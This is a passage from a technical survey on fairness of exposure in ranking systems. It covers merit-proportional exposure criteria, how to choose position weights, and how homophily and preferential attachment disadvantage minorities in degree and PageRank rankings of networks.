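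Averaging the exposures before dividing them fixes this flaw. Each candidate's average exposure is 0.815, so the ratio is 1. Singh and Joachims calculate their ratios in this order. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would also work, because the logarithms of 0.63 and 1.58 cancel.

A more serious problem is that scores from lists of different lengths are not comparable. If the network ranked all 1,000 people and put every minority member below every majority member, the order would be the worst possible for the minority. Yet with logarithmic weights the minority's exposure ratio would be 0.79, better than the 0.66 of the running list. The weights fall so slowly that place 1,000 still has a weight of 0.10, as if one reader in ten got that far. Setting the weight to zero beyond the places that readers see, as *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) does in its model of shoppers, fixes this. The minority's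 exposure in the worst order would then be zero.

Some scores also stay high when a small group gets far less exposure than its target. Schumacher and colleagues test a version of the attention-weighted share that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and rescale it so that 1 is perfect. The running list scores 0.996 against the population, although the minority's exposure is 29% short of its target. A list with no minority members scores 0.89, and a list with no majority members scores 0.39. An auditor who saw only the 0.89 might think the list was nearly fair. Reporting the minority's exposure as a fraction of its target avoids this problem, giving 0.71 for the running list and 0 for the list with no minority members.

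A metric that fails one of the thirteen properties isn't necessarily flawed. One property requires the score to get worse whenever a majority member is added to the bottom of a list, but a score based on attention-weighted share can improve. For example, if a quarter of the population is protected and a list of two has a protected person in second place, the protected group has 39% of the exposure. Adding a majority member in third place lowers this to 30%, closer to the target of 25%, so the score improves. That is reasonable if the target is exact, but not if it is a minimum.

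Pairwise parity was the only measure whose extreme scores stayed the same for lists of any length and groups of any size. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often each ranks higher. If the ten people on the running list were the whole pool, the minority member would rank higher in 3 of the 16 pairs. Pairwise parity lacks only one of the properties that apply to it, but that property is important. It gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as a swap at the bottom, so it ignores the unequal attention that exposure is supposed to capture.

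### When the weights are wrong

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows how much attention each place gets. Patro and colleagues list reasons to doubt this. Attention depends on the layout of the page, which many platforms change automatically, and on images, fonts and the summaries beside each result. An item can also attract more attention than its place usually gets because it stands out from its neighbours. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, give the example of a list of academic papers in which one has far more citations than the others.

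Platforms can estimate the weights by experiment, for instance by moving items around at random and counting clicks, as Collins and colleagues did in their recommendation study. Outside auditors usually can't, but they can try several plausible sets of weights and report whether the conclusion holds, as in the table above for the running list. Heuss and colleagues suggest a third option for stochastic rankings. Many different lotteries usually produce the same table of probabilities, so a system can choose one that rarely shows lists with conspicuous outliers, because nobody can estimate the exposure in those lists. In their tests, this greatly reduced the number of such lists, with no loss of fairness or usefulness compared with existing methods.

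### Exposure and benefit

Even accurate weights measure only attention, but people usually want a job, a sale or a reader from a ranking. Patro and colleagues argue that this gap between exposure and benefit can undermine a fairness criterion. If employers discriminate, two applicants with the same exposure will not get the same number of interviews. They also cite a user survey on online hiring in which the effect of fair ranking algorithms depended substantially on the job description and the candidates' profiles.

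The value of exposure also depends on when it comes. A news story loses its value within days, and a restaurant gains more from a high place at dinner time than in the middle of the afternoon. Early exposure can also build on itself, because clicks raise an item's estimated relevance and so its later rank. Two sellers with equal exposure over a year can end up in very different positions if one got it in January and the other in December. Some attention comes from outside the ranking, through advertisements, "you may also like" panels or links from other sites.

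A criterion can also change people's behaviour. If every item is due equal exposure, a seller can gain by listing the same product several times. Averaging exposure for each seller, as Li and colleagues do, doesn't remove this incentive, since a seller with twice as many listings and the same average still gets twice the total. Using each seller's total exposure instead would remove it, but would also penalise sellers who really do have more to offer.

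The main reply to the objection about benefit is that exposure is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. In the model in *Equity vs. Equality*, a shopper buys an item only if it is relevant and the shopper has looked at it, so an item that nobody sees earns nothing, however good it is. Exposure is also the part of the process that the ranking system controls, since a platform can decide who appears at the top but not whom an employer calls.

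This reply supports using exposure to measure what the ranking does, but it doesn't show that equal exposure leads to equal results. Suppose that when employers look at equally good candidates, they contact women half as often as men. Equal exposure would then give women half as many contacts, and equal contacts would require giving women twice as much exposure. Whether a platform should make up for other people's discrimination is a moral question.

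Researchers who care about outcomes can try to measure them directly. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) proposes a fairness criterion based on providers' income instead of their exposure. Patro and colleagues recommend simulating how a ranking affects people over time, but warn that researchers outside the platforms rarely have the data for it. Public datasets of user ratings, for example, leave out changes in the interface and the other recommendations on the page. An outside auditor can at least see the order of a list and calculate exposure from it.

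## Exposure in proportion to merit

Equal exposure between groups does not account for how good the candidates are. Sorting by relevance does, but a tiny lead in merit can bring a large lead in attention. A third family of criteria gives people exposure in proportion to their merit, which in practice nearly always means their estimated relevance to the search. *Beyond Exposure* describes exposure in proportion to relevance as the most common fairness metric in current online ranking algorithms.

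Exposure in proportion to merit is a stricter requirement than ranking better candidates above worse ones. A list sorted by relevance always meets the weaker requirement, however much more attention the first place gets than the second.

### Equal ratios between groups

Singh and Joachims compare each group's average exposure with its average relevance and require the two ratios to match:

average exposure of group A / average relevance of group A = average exposure of group B / average relevance of group B

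On the sorted list of six applicants, the three men have an average exposure of 0.71 and an average relevance of 0.79, a ratio of about 0.90. The women's ratio is 0.39/0.76, or about 0.51, so the men get about 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance. A lottery over lists could meet the criterion by giving the men an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54, a 4% difference that matches the men's 4% lead in relevance. The ranking would be slightly more useful to employers than under the lottery for equal exposure, because the men would get slightly more exposure.

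Sometimes no lottery can meet the criterion. With logarithmic weights, the top three people in a list of six get at most 1.8 times the exposure of the bottom three. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the men would be due about 40 times as much exposure as the women, so even the sorted list would count as unfair to the men. Ratios also become unstable as relevance approaches zero. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* lists both the ratio and a version of the criterion that avoids division. The second version multiplies each item's exposure by the other item's relevance and compares the products.

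Singh and Joachims also apply the criterion to clicks. In their model, a person's chance of being clicked is their exposure times their relevance. If each person's clicks must be proportional to their relevance, the relevance cancels out and everyone needs the same exposure, which means a random order. They doubt that this version makes sense for individuals.

### Equity of attention over many rankings

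The group criterion says nothing about how a group's members share their exposure. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the same proportion to each person and add it up over a series of rankings:

total attention of person 1 / total relevance of person 1 = total attention of person 2 / total relevance of person 2, and so on for every pair

*Equity of Attention* measures unfairness over a series of rankings. It rescales the attention and the relevance in each ranking so that each sums to 1 across everyone in it. It then totals each person's attention and relevance over the series, takes the absolute gap between the two totals, and adds up these gaps across all people.

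In the six-applicant list, the first man has 17% of the relevance and gets 30% of the attention, while the last woman has 16% of the relevance and gets 11%. The third man also gets slightly less attention than his share of the relevance, which the group ratio doesn't show. The gaps for all six applicants sum to 0.30, and this total grows by the same amount every time the website shows the list, reaching 30 after a hundred showings.

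To prevent this, Biega and colleagues use a program that searches, before each new ranking, for the order that leaves the smallest total gap while keeping the list's quality from falling below a chosen floor. They tested it on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong (1,728 to 4,529 per city), using guests' review ratings as the measure of relevance. One set of tests assumed that the top listing got all the attention. In those tests, unfairness grew at a constant rate under a fixed order, but without a quality floor the program brought it back close to zero each time every listing had been ranked first.

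Turn-taking worked because most Airbnb ratings are high and close together. In a test with artificial scores that fell steeply from one place to the next, requiring the list to keep even half its original quality made the program return the sorted order every time.

### Expected exposure and the ideal policy

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, start from a different principle: for a given search, no item should expect more or less exposure than another item of the same relevance. They imagine an ideal policy that always puts more relevant items above less relevant ones and shuffles items of equal relevance at random. Each item's average exposure under this policy is its target, and the score of a real system is its expected exposure loss:

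loss = the sum, over all items, of (expected exposure − target exposure)²

Multiplying out the square separates how concentrated the exposure is from how much of it goes to relevant items, and a designer has to trade one off against the other. Concentration is highest for a fixed order and lowest for a completely random one. Diaz and colleagues compared two ways of adding randomness to existing rankings. Drawing the order with odds based on the relevance scores gave a better trade-off at every level of concentration than swapping items at random.

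They also measure each search separately, whereas equity of attention adds up over different searches. They are concerned that a system might make up for someone's missing attention in the wrong search, for instance by showing a neglected engineer to people looking for an accountant.

In this approach, relevance only sets the order of the levels. How much more exposure a higher level gets depends on how quickly readers lose interest, not on the size of the gap in relevance. The choice of levels therefore matters a great deal. If the website keeps the applicants' scores to two decimal places, each applicant has their own level and the sorted list is already ideal. If it rounds the scores to one decimal place, all six applicants score 0.8 and the ideal policy is to shuffle them.

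| Criterion | Score of the sorted list | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ratios between groups | Men 0.90, women 0.51 | Average exposure of 0.56 for men and 0.54 for women |
| Equity of attention | Gaps of 0.30 per showing | Between 16% and 17% of the attention for each applicant over time |
| Expected exposure, scores to one decimal place | Loss of 0.29 | Exposure of 0.55 for each applicant |
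| Expected exposure, scores to two decimal places | Loss of 0 | The sorted list |

### The argument for merit

The case for exposure in proportion to merit rests on four claims:

1. Attention is a good that rankings distribute.
2. Merit is the right ground for distributing it.
3. The system measures merit without bias against any group.
4. Attention should rise in direct proportion to merit.

Each claim has drawn objections, and people who accept one may reject the next.

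### Attention from the right people

Exposure is only a rough guide to how much people benefit from attention. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, point out that it also matters who is looking. A ranking could show men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones and still give everyone the exposure their relevance calls for.

They illustrate the problem with two users, two items and one visible place per user. The relevance scores for items A and B are 0.8 and 0.3 for the first user, and 0.5 and 0.4 for the second. Item A has a total relevance of 1.3 and B has 0.7, so proportional exposure gives B an average of 0.7 showings out of two. The most useful way to do this is to show B to the second user 70% of the time. B then reaches 0.28 interested users on average, compared with 0.35 under a random order.

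A better division would always show A to the first user and B to the second. A would then reach 0.8 interested users and B 0.4. Both would do better than in a random order, and neither would gain by trading places with the other. Saito and Joachims propose these two conditions as the test of a fair ranking. Their method chooses the ranking that maximizes the product of the items' benefits, which in this example is this division.

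A defender of proportional exposure could answer that no item is entitled to do as well as it would in a random order, and that a weaker item may rightly do worse. Saito and Joachims chose random order as their baseline for the practical reasons that a platform can provide it without optimization and that items that do worse are likely to leave. The second reason might not persuade a platform whose sellers have nowhere else to go.

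*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) raises a related objection, that on platforms that match users with each other, exposure in proportion to merit retains users only if it happens to give both popular and less popular users what they need to stay.

### Merit as the ground

Biega and colleagues take their principle from research on equity in psychology and economics, which holds that what people get out should be proportional to what they put in. They acknowledge that applying it to rankings is a moral claim. The principle also protects searchers, since a criterion that ignores merit can fill a page with irrelevant results.

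A weakness of using relevance scores to measure merit is that they were designed to estimate how useful a result is to the person searching, which may not be what makes someone deserve attention. In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) ask whose value the score should reflect. A job seeker benefits from being seen by employers who are likely to hire her, while an employer benefits from seeing people who are qualified and likely to stay. A third view is that some people deserve attention for what they have done, regardless of who benefits. Balagopalan et al. suspect that researchers have used relevance mainly because it was convenient.

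The objection matters more for some rankings than for others. Singh and Joachims note that the books in a library have no strong claim against a reader who wants a particular book, but job candidates might. For a website that lists election candidates, Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention for all, regardless of merit.

### Measuring merit without bias

If the women's slightly lower scores in the six-applicant example result only from employers' bias, the true scores are equal and each group should get an average exposure of 0.55. The proportional criterion would give the women 0.54, about 2% less than that, while the sorted list gives them 29% less.

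The criterion protects people much less against a large bias. Suppose prejudice cut the women's scores in half, to an average of 0.38. The men would then be due 2.1 times as much exposure as the women, but the sorted list gives them only 1.8 times. An auditor who trusted the scores would conclude that the sorted list favoured the women. Exposure in proportion to scores passes a bias on at roughly its original size, so it improves on sorting only when the bias is small.

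Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention when designers suspect a bias and cannot confidently correct it. This avoids the bias but also discards any accurate information in the scores.

Balagopalan and colleagues list five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to divide exposure:

- Credibility: people with more true merit get higher scores.
- Consistency: the scores settle down as the system gets more data.
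- Stability: repeated runs with unimportant differences give similar scores.
- Comparability: if one person or group has twice the merit of another, it has about twice the score.
- Availability: everyone has a score, and the scores are unbiased.

A sorted list needs little more than the first three because it uses only the order of the scores, while proportional exposure depends heavily on comparability because it uses the ratios between scores.

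To test whether scores based on clicks meet these conditions, they simulated users who were more likely to look at the top results, and trained a ranking model on the clicks with a standard correction for position. They used two artificial datasets and one of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items whose true relevance they knew or assumed. On all three datasets, the scores met the first three conditions but not comparability or availability. The correlations between the scores and the true relevance of individual items were only 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27.

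The failure on availability is less worrying than it sounds, because every item had a score. The test failed because the scores were distributed differently from the true values. Some difference was inevitable, since the true values came in a few grades whereas the scores were continuous.

Balagopalan and colleagues found that measuring fairness with a model's relevance scores instead of true relevance mostly made little difference. On one of their artificial datasets, one group's exposure-to-relevance ratio was 3.42 times the other's with true relevance and 3.41 times with the model's scores. When they made one group much larger than the other, the error reached about 0.1 in either direction, and at some group sizes the system looked fairer than it was.

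These results are better evidence about noise than about prejudice, because in the artificial data both groups had the same average relevance by design and the simulated users clicked without regard to group. Real users' clicks may depend on group, and the groups' average scores could then be wrong in a way that this experiment would not reveal.

### Where the baseline is hidden

A proportional criterion sets each group's target exposure according to its merit, so the baseline depends on how merit is measured. If a ranking system estimates merit from clicks, citations or links, exposure in proportion to merit reproduces any inequality in those signals.

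Suppose links count as merit in the running example. The minority has 10.5% of the links and 14.2% of the exposure, so it gets about 1.4 times as much exposure per link as the majority. By this criterion the minority is over-exposed, even though its share of exposure is well below its share of the population. A list with a single minority member, in third place, would come closer to the target.

Estimating merit from clicks can also reproduce an existing inequality. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which research teams tried to rank academic papers fairly for authors from more and less developed economies. The organizers compared authors' expected exposure with a target set by an ideal policy. To estimate the papers' relevance, they took clicks on the first thirty results of a real search engine, corrected for position,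 and then marked each paper as relevant or irrelevant to a search. If users tended to skip good papers from poorer countries, those papers would count as irrelevant and their authors' target exposure would fall. Correcting for position doesn't help, because it removes only the effect of where a paper appeared on the page.

Citations partly measure past exposure. Papers that happened to come first in the economics email were cited more, so a ranking that treats citations as merit would reward some papers for past luck.

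Diaz and colleagues warn that if relevance grades tend to be lower for authors from an under-represented group, that group will be under-exposed even when the loss is zero. They suggest that a different target may then be more appropriate. Their method allows other targets. Replacing the ideal policy's exposure with equal shares for the groups, or with the groups' shares of the population, produces a criterion that ignores merit.

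Designers can still use clicks or links, since a link may be good evidence that someone is worth following. But calling the criterion merit-based doesn't settle whether the ranking should reproduce an existing inequality, and a designer who measures merit by links has already chosen to reproduce the inequality in links.

### Why proportion?

Saito and Joachims argue that nobody has given a principled reason for making exposure proportional to merit, merit squared, or any other particular function of merit. The choice hardly matters for the six applicants, since squaring the scores would raise the extra exposure due to the men from 4% to about 8%. It matters more when scores are far apart, because under squaring, someone with twice the merit of another person would be due four times the exposure.

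Proportional exposure depends on where the merit scale starts. On a five-star scale, an apartment with five stars is due 25% more attention than one with four if merit equals the number of stars, but 33% more if one star, the lowest rating, means no merit. Biega and colleagues use the ratings unchanged, but say a platform could transform them if it knew more about how they relate to merit.

The one good argument for direct proportion is that, as Biega and colleagues point out, if every individual gets attention in proportion to relevance, so does every group. If exposure were proportional to merit squared, two musicians with a merit of 1 would together be due half as much exposure as one musician with a merit of 2. This is a good reason to prefer direct proportion where merit can be added across people, as sales and readers can. It is a much weaker reason for a job vacancy, because two half-qualified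 surgeons cannot replace a qualified one.

The alternatives don't require a function that converts merit into exposure, but they require other choices. Diaz and colleagues' method requires levels of relevance, and Saito and Joachims' method requires a measure of benefit and a reason to use random order as a baseline.

### How far the metrics agree

The choice between metrics would matter less if they usually ranked systems in the same order. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* tested this by running the metrics on the same rankings and measuring how similarly each pair ordered the systems from fairest to least fair. One set of systems had 4 book recommenders, with women authors as the protected group. The other three sets had 14, 23 and 5 academic search systems, with authors from less developed economies as the protected group.

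The metrics did not clearly agree overall, and pairs that agreed on one set often disagreed on another. The most consistent pair was expected exposure loss and an attention-weighted share with equal exposure as its target, which is surprising because only the first accounts for relevance. The results for the smallest sets are weak evidence either way, because four systems form only six pairs and a few agreements could easily be chance. The results do not establish which differences between the metrics caused the disagreements.

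The published version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022), adds tests of how sensitive the metrics are to their settings. In a talk on the paper, Raj reported that almost all of them changed with their parameters, such as how patient readers are assumed to be. Expected exposure loss was also highly sensitive to the choice of position weights. The click version of Singh and Joachims's ratio was extremely sensitive, and ratios in general can become infinite when a list contains nobody from one group.

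To measure fairness that accounts for merit, *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* recommends expected exposure loss, because it works with more than two groups and with people who belong partly to several. Where few items have relevance judgements, it recommends the measure based on equity of attention, which can use the system's own estimates of relevance. But the system is then judged against its own estimates, so one that underestimates women's relevance and gives them exposure in proportion to those estimates would get a perfect score.

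In more recent work, Rampisela examined measures that tie the exposure of individual items to their relevance and found flaws in all of them. Some can't be computed in certain cases, some nearly duplicate each other, and some give almost every system a nearly perfect fairness score. Rampisela also proposed judging fairness and relevance together by measuring how far a system is from the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations at which neither can improve without the other getting worse. Someone still has to choose a point on that frontier, because some points offer more fairness and others more relevance.

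## Degree as a baseline, and how rankings change it

A ranking that treats links as merit uses the existing distribution of links as its baseline. Network researchers call a person's number of links their degree. A group can have a much smaller share of the links than of the people, even if its members are just as worth following as everyone else. Sorting people by degree then usually widens the gap.

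### Where unequal degree comes from

Homophily, the tendency of people to link to others of their own group, comes partly from personal preference and partly from opportunity, since people meet at schools and workplaces where one group may dominate (Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi, 2024, *Stronger together?*). Its effect depends on group size, because someone who mostly links to their own group has many possible contacts if the group is large and few if it is small.

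Preferential attachment is the tendency of new links to go to people who already have many. In its simplest form, someone with 20 links is twice as likely to get the next one as someone with 10. By itself, this makes some people far better connected than others without favouring either group. But if one group already has fewer links, it also gets fewer new ones.

### Deriving the 10.5%

We can calculate the figure for the running example from homophily and group size alone. Suppose any two people in the same group have a 2% chance of being linked, and any two people in different groups have a 0.5% chance. Everyone is then four times as likely to link to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other.

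| | Expected links to the minority | Expected links to the majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each minority member | 199 × 0.02, about 4 | 800 × 0.005 = 4 | about 8 |
| Each majority member | 200 × 0.005 = 1 | 799 × 0.02, about 16 | about 17 |

The 200 minority members together have about 1,596 link ends and the 800 majority members have about 13,584, so the minority's share is 10.5%.

Links between the groups help the minority catch up, because the 800 such links average four per minority member and only one per majority member. The minority still falls behind because its members have 199 possible contacts in their own group, while majority members have 799. To reach the majority's average number of links, minority members would have to link to one another with a probability of about 6.5%, more than three times the majority's 2%.

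This calculation does not depend on anyone's ability. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022) makes the same point about simulated networks, where unequal visibility arises regardless of individuals' abilities.

### How far the figure depends on the model

Oliveira and colleagues studied networks of the same kind, in which only chance and group membership decide who links to whom. They assume that when a minority becomes more inclined to link within the group, it becomes less inclined to link outside it by the same amount. In a large network, this change in the minority's linking widens the gap between the groups' average degrees if the minority makes up less than 25% of the people, however homophilic the majority is.

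In the running example, such a change might raise the chance of a link between two minority members from 2% to 2.25% and lower the chance of a link between the groups from 0.5% to 0.375%. The minority's average would fall from 8.0 links to 7.5 and the majority's from 17.0 to 16.7, and the minority's share of link ends would drop to 10.1%.

The 25% threshold applies only to the gap. By the same formulas, the minority's average keeps falling until the minority is a third of the network. Between a quarter and a third, the gap narrows only because the majority's average falls faster.

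These results depend on people having fewer links when they have fewer similar people to link to. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, assume instead that everyone who joins makes the same number of links. A newcomer chooses each existing person with a probability proportional to that person's degree, multiplied by a homophily parameter h if the two belong to the same group and by 1 − h if they don't. At h = 0.5, group membership doesn't affect the choice. At h = 0.8, a newcomer is four times as likely to choose a member of their own group as a member of the other group with the same degree, which matches the preference in the running example.

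For a minority of 20% and h = 0.8, their equation gives the minority about 16% of the link ends, compared with 10.5% in the running network. Every newcomer makes the same number of links, so the minority makes 20% of them, but it receives only about 12%. The two models differ more under complete segregation, where the minority would have 20% of the link ends in the growth model but only 5.9% in the running network.

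Neither assumption fits every network. A researcher who wants thirty references for a paper will find thirty, but someone who befriends only people from their own country may have fewer friends where that community is small.

In the growth model, an early disadvantage also compounds. With the same settings, by the time the network has grown a hundredfold, an average minority member's links have multiplied by about 6 and an average majority member's by about 11. Many minority newcomers add to this gap by linking to majority members, because most of the popular people are in the majority.

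### Link shares in real networks

Minorities don't always have fewer links than their size suggests. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, use four real networks whose links have a direction, such as from a citing paper to a cited one. Their counts of links within and between groups give these shares:

| Network | Smaller group | Share of the network's members | Share of incoming links |
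|---|---|---|---|
| Citations between physics papers | Papers on classical statistical mechanics | 38% | 32% |
| Retweets on Twitter | Users classed as hateful | 11% | 35% |
| Links between US political blogs | Left-leaning blogs | 48% | 49% |
| Wikipedia links between US politicians | Women | 15% | 11% |

Women politicians, like the minority in the running example, have a smaller share of links than of the population, though their gap is narrower than the minority's. Hateful users' share of links is about three times their share of the population, so using population share as the baseline would reduce their visibility, and using link share would preserve it.

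Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, compared groups of authors in six fields by the ratio of citations received to citations given, and found that a minority's ratio can be lower or higher than the majority's. Women had a lower ratio than men in all six fields. The gap was largest in political science and economics, where women are 34% and 28% of authors, and smallest in psychology. Authors at the hundred top-ranked universities are also a minority, but their ratio was much higher than everyone else's.

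Their growth model, which combines group size, homophily and preferential attachment, reproduces these patterns. In the model, raising the number of women often doesn't close the gap, because biased citing and cumulative advantage remain. The model's fit to the data doesn't prove that homophily causes the gap. Other researchers have pointed to differences in topics, journals, self-promotion and time lost to childcare, which could produce similar counts.

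### Sharing by degree and sorting by degree

"Following the links" can mean two different things. One is sharing out exposure in proportion to links, which would give the minority 10.5% of the exposure in the running example. A simple way to do this is to fill each place by lottery, with each person's chance proportional to their degree. On average, about one of the ten places would go to a minority member, although about a third of the lists would have none.

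A ranking could instead sort people by degree, as "most followed" lists do. In the example network, the tenth-best-connected person would have about 27 links. Minority members have 8 on average, and the chance that any of the 200 has enough links for the top ten is well below one in a thousand. The best-connected minority member would typically rank around 400th.

Sorting is so much harsher because the top of a list depends on the extremes of a distribution, where a difference in averages has the largest effect. Majority members have about twice as many links as minority members on average, but about a quarter of the majority have 20 links or more, compared with roughly one minority member in 4,000.

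The minority's share of the links is 9.5 percentage points below its share of the people. Sharing in proportion to degree reproduces that gap. Sorting by degree widens it to 20 points, even though it uses only the links. The network almost certainly uses some other signal as well, because sorting by degree would be very unlikely to put minority members in places 6 and 10 of the running list.

An operator who wants to respect members' existing choices can't justify a sorted list by those choices alone, because the members gave the minority about a tenth of their links and the sorted list gives it no places.

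### The minority representation profile

*Minority Representation in Network Rankings* (Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk, 2025) describes the whole ranking with a minority representation profile, which gives the minority's share of the K people with the highest degree, for every K from 1 to the size of the network. A ranking is proportional if, at every K, this share equals the minority's share of the population, on average or in the limit of a very large network.

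They work out the profile for networks like the running one, with one link probability inside the minority, another inside the majority and a third between the groups. A group's preference for its own members is its inside probability minus the between-group probability. For a network of n people in which both groups prefer their own, there are three main outcomes:

- Proportional: if both preferences are much smaller than 1/√n, chance differences between individuals hide the group difference, and the minority gets its population share at every depth.
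- Skewed: if the preferences are about as large as 1/√n, the minority gets some places at the top but usually not its population share.
- Exclusion: if the majority's preference times its population share exceeds the minority's preference times its own share by a margin of at least about √(log n / n), the majority fills the top of the ranking. The first minority member then appears only after practically all of the majority.

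Exclusion can also favour the minority. For a minority of 20%, this requires an in-group preference more than four times as strong as the majority's, because the minority has only a quarter as many members to link to.

In the skewed case, the formula for the profile can be understood by picturing each group's degrees as a bell curve, with the same width but a different centre. To find the minority's share of the top 10%, one finds the degree that a tenth of all people exceed, then calculates what fraction of the people above it belong to the minority.

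For example, suppose a network has 1,000 people, 20% of them in the minority, and the chance of a link is 15% between groups and 16.6% within them. Minority members would have about 153 links on average and majority members about 163. The minority would have 19% of all link ends, very close to its share of the population, but only about 2% of the first ten places. The table compares this network with the running example and with the growth model of Karimi and colleagues at h = 0.8. All three have a 20% minority, and the figures are approximate.

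| Minority's share of | Running network | Dense network | Growing network with preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link ends | 10.5% | 19% | 16% |
| First 1% of places | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| First 10% of places | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| First 50% of places | under 1% | 10% | 16% |

In all three networks, sorting by degree gives the minority a smaller share of the top ranks than its share of the links. The size of this loss varies a lot, and a group's share of the links predicts it poorly. The minority with 19% of the links does worse at the top than the one with 16%, because nearly everyone in the dense network has a similar number of links, so a small shift in the average changes who ranks first. Preferential attachment makes the number of links vary so much within each group that a few minority members reach the top.

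Shen and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply to the running network, because it assumes a much denser one, in which people stay linked to a fixed fraction of everyone else as the network grows. With a fraction of 15%, a member of a platform with a million users would need about 150,000 links. An average person in the running network is linked to about 1.5% of the others.

Direct calculation shows that the minority is excluded in the running example network, although a literal reading of the conditions would suggest that it isn't. The margin for exclusion is 0.009, far below √(log n / n), which is 0.083 for 1,000 people. Chance differences between people are smaller in a sparse network, so a smaller difference in link probabilities is enough to separate the groups. In Shen and colleagues' model, a sparser network also gives a more unbalanced ranking if the preferences stay the same.

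### PageRank and Who-to-Follow

Many network rankings use more than a count of links. PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, gives a person more credit for a link from someone who is important and has few other links. It models a random walker who usually follows a link from the current person and sometimes jumps to a random one. A person's score reflects how often the walker visits them. Espín-Noboa and colleagues use the standard setting, in which the walker follows a link 85% of the time.

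On the running network, PageRank would give the minority about 13% of the total score, slightly more than its share of the links, because a fifth of the random jumps land on minority members. If the network sorted people by these scores, the top ten would still almost certainly contain only majority members. So PageRank also gives very different results depending on whether a designer uses its scores to divide exposure or to sort people.

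Twitter built Who-to-Follow to suggest accounts to its users. For each user, the algorithm takes random walks through nearby links to find a "circle of trust", then ranks accounts that are connected to this circle but that the user doesn't yet follow. Espín-Noboa and colleagues scored each account by the number of users who would see it among their ten suggestions.

To study both algorithms, they simulated networks of 2,000 people with about 6,000 links. The minority made up between 10% and 50% of the people. Each group had its own homophily setting, from 0 (its members link only to the other group) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (only to their own). They generated ten networks for each of the 605 combinations of these settings. New links depended on homophily and on how many incoming links a person already had.

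They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of individuals' scores, and inequity by comparing groups. At each depth of the ranking, they subtracted the minority's share of the population from its share of the places, then averaged the differences over all depths. They call this average the mean error. It is negative if the minority gets too few places, and they counted anything between −0.05 and +0.05 as fair.

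The mean error depended mainly on the majority's homophily. When the majority was homophilic, the minority usually got less than its population share of the top places. When both groups were neutral, it got about its share, and when the majority preferred to link to the minority, it got more. In the paper, "amplify" refers to this last outcome, a larger share for the minority, and not to a larger inequality. The minority's homophily could offset the majority's. For example, a 10% minority got less than its share when the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and no lower than the minority's.

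They also switched the mechanisms on and off. With preferential attachment alone, PageRank scores were moderately unequal (a Gini coefficient of about 0.5), but each group's share matched its share of the population. With homophily alone, the groups' shares were often far from their population shares. With both, the Gini coefficient rose to between 0.7 and 0.9. So in these networks, preferential attachment mostly makes individuals unequal, and homophily determines which group benefits.

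A minority that was underrepresented in the top 5% usually remained underrepresented much further down the ranking, in some networks as far as the top 80%. An employer who doubles the length of a shortlist taken from such a ranking will therefore see more minority candidates, but their share of the list may hardly change.

The fairness range in these simulations is lenient when the minority is small. If the minority is 10% of the population and has 5% of the places on average, the mean error is −0.05, so the ranking counts as fair even though the minority has only half its proportional share. Averaging over all depths also gives the top 60% as much weight as the top 5%, although almost all readers would care more about the top 5%. An excess at one depth can cancel a shortfall at another. The simulations rank finished networks, so they leave out feedback. In practice, people follow some of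 the accounts an algorithm suggests, which changes the links it will use next time.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that a minority facing a homophilic majority can improve its position by becoming even more homophilic than the majority. Oliveira and colleagues found that more homophily leaves a small minority further behind. The results differ because Espín-Noboa and colleagues fix how active each person is, so a minority member who favours their own group gives it links that the majority would otherwise have received. In the model of Oliveira and colleagues, members of a small group who favour their own lose more links outside the group than they gain inside it. The advice may therefore work for citations, where authors have a roughly fixed number of references to give, but fail for friendships. Even for citations, it asks the disadvantaged group to change its behaviour and cite fewer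 papers by the majority, some of which may be more useful.

### Degree rankings of real networks

Karimi and colleagues fitted the homophily settings of their growth model to each of four real networks, then compared the minority's predicted share of the best-connected people with its actual share.

In a Brazilian network of sexual contacts, sex workers were 40% of the 16,730 people, and every link joined a worker and a client. The workers had more than 40% of the top places, as expected, because the smaller group had half of all the link ends. On a dating site where most links also ran between groups, the smaller group again had more than its share of the top places. In a network of 280,200 computer scientists linked by co-authorship, women were 22% of the people and homophily was mild, at about 0.57. Women had slightly less than 22% of the top places.

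The fourth was the physics citation network in the table of link shares above, where almost all citations stay within one of two subfields. Papers from the smaller subfield made up a much smaller share of the top of the degree ranking than of the network as a whole. Most results from the four networks fell within the range the model produced, which supports the model's explanation of how such rankings arise, although this is a small test.

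Espín-Noboa and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same physics network. Its PageRank results most resembled those of a model with preferential attachment and no homophily, in which both groups get about their population share. The two findings can both be true, because one concerns the top of a degree ranking and the other an average over an entire PageRank ranking. An auditor could therefore find a network nearly fair on the average measure even though the places people see go mostly to one group.

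Recorded links can also differ from real ones. Shen and colleagues studied contact diaries kept by students at a French high school. Of the 83 students in their analysis, 45% were girls, but only one of the ten students named most often was a girl.

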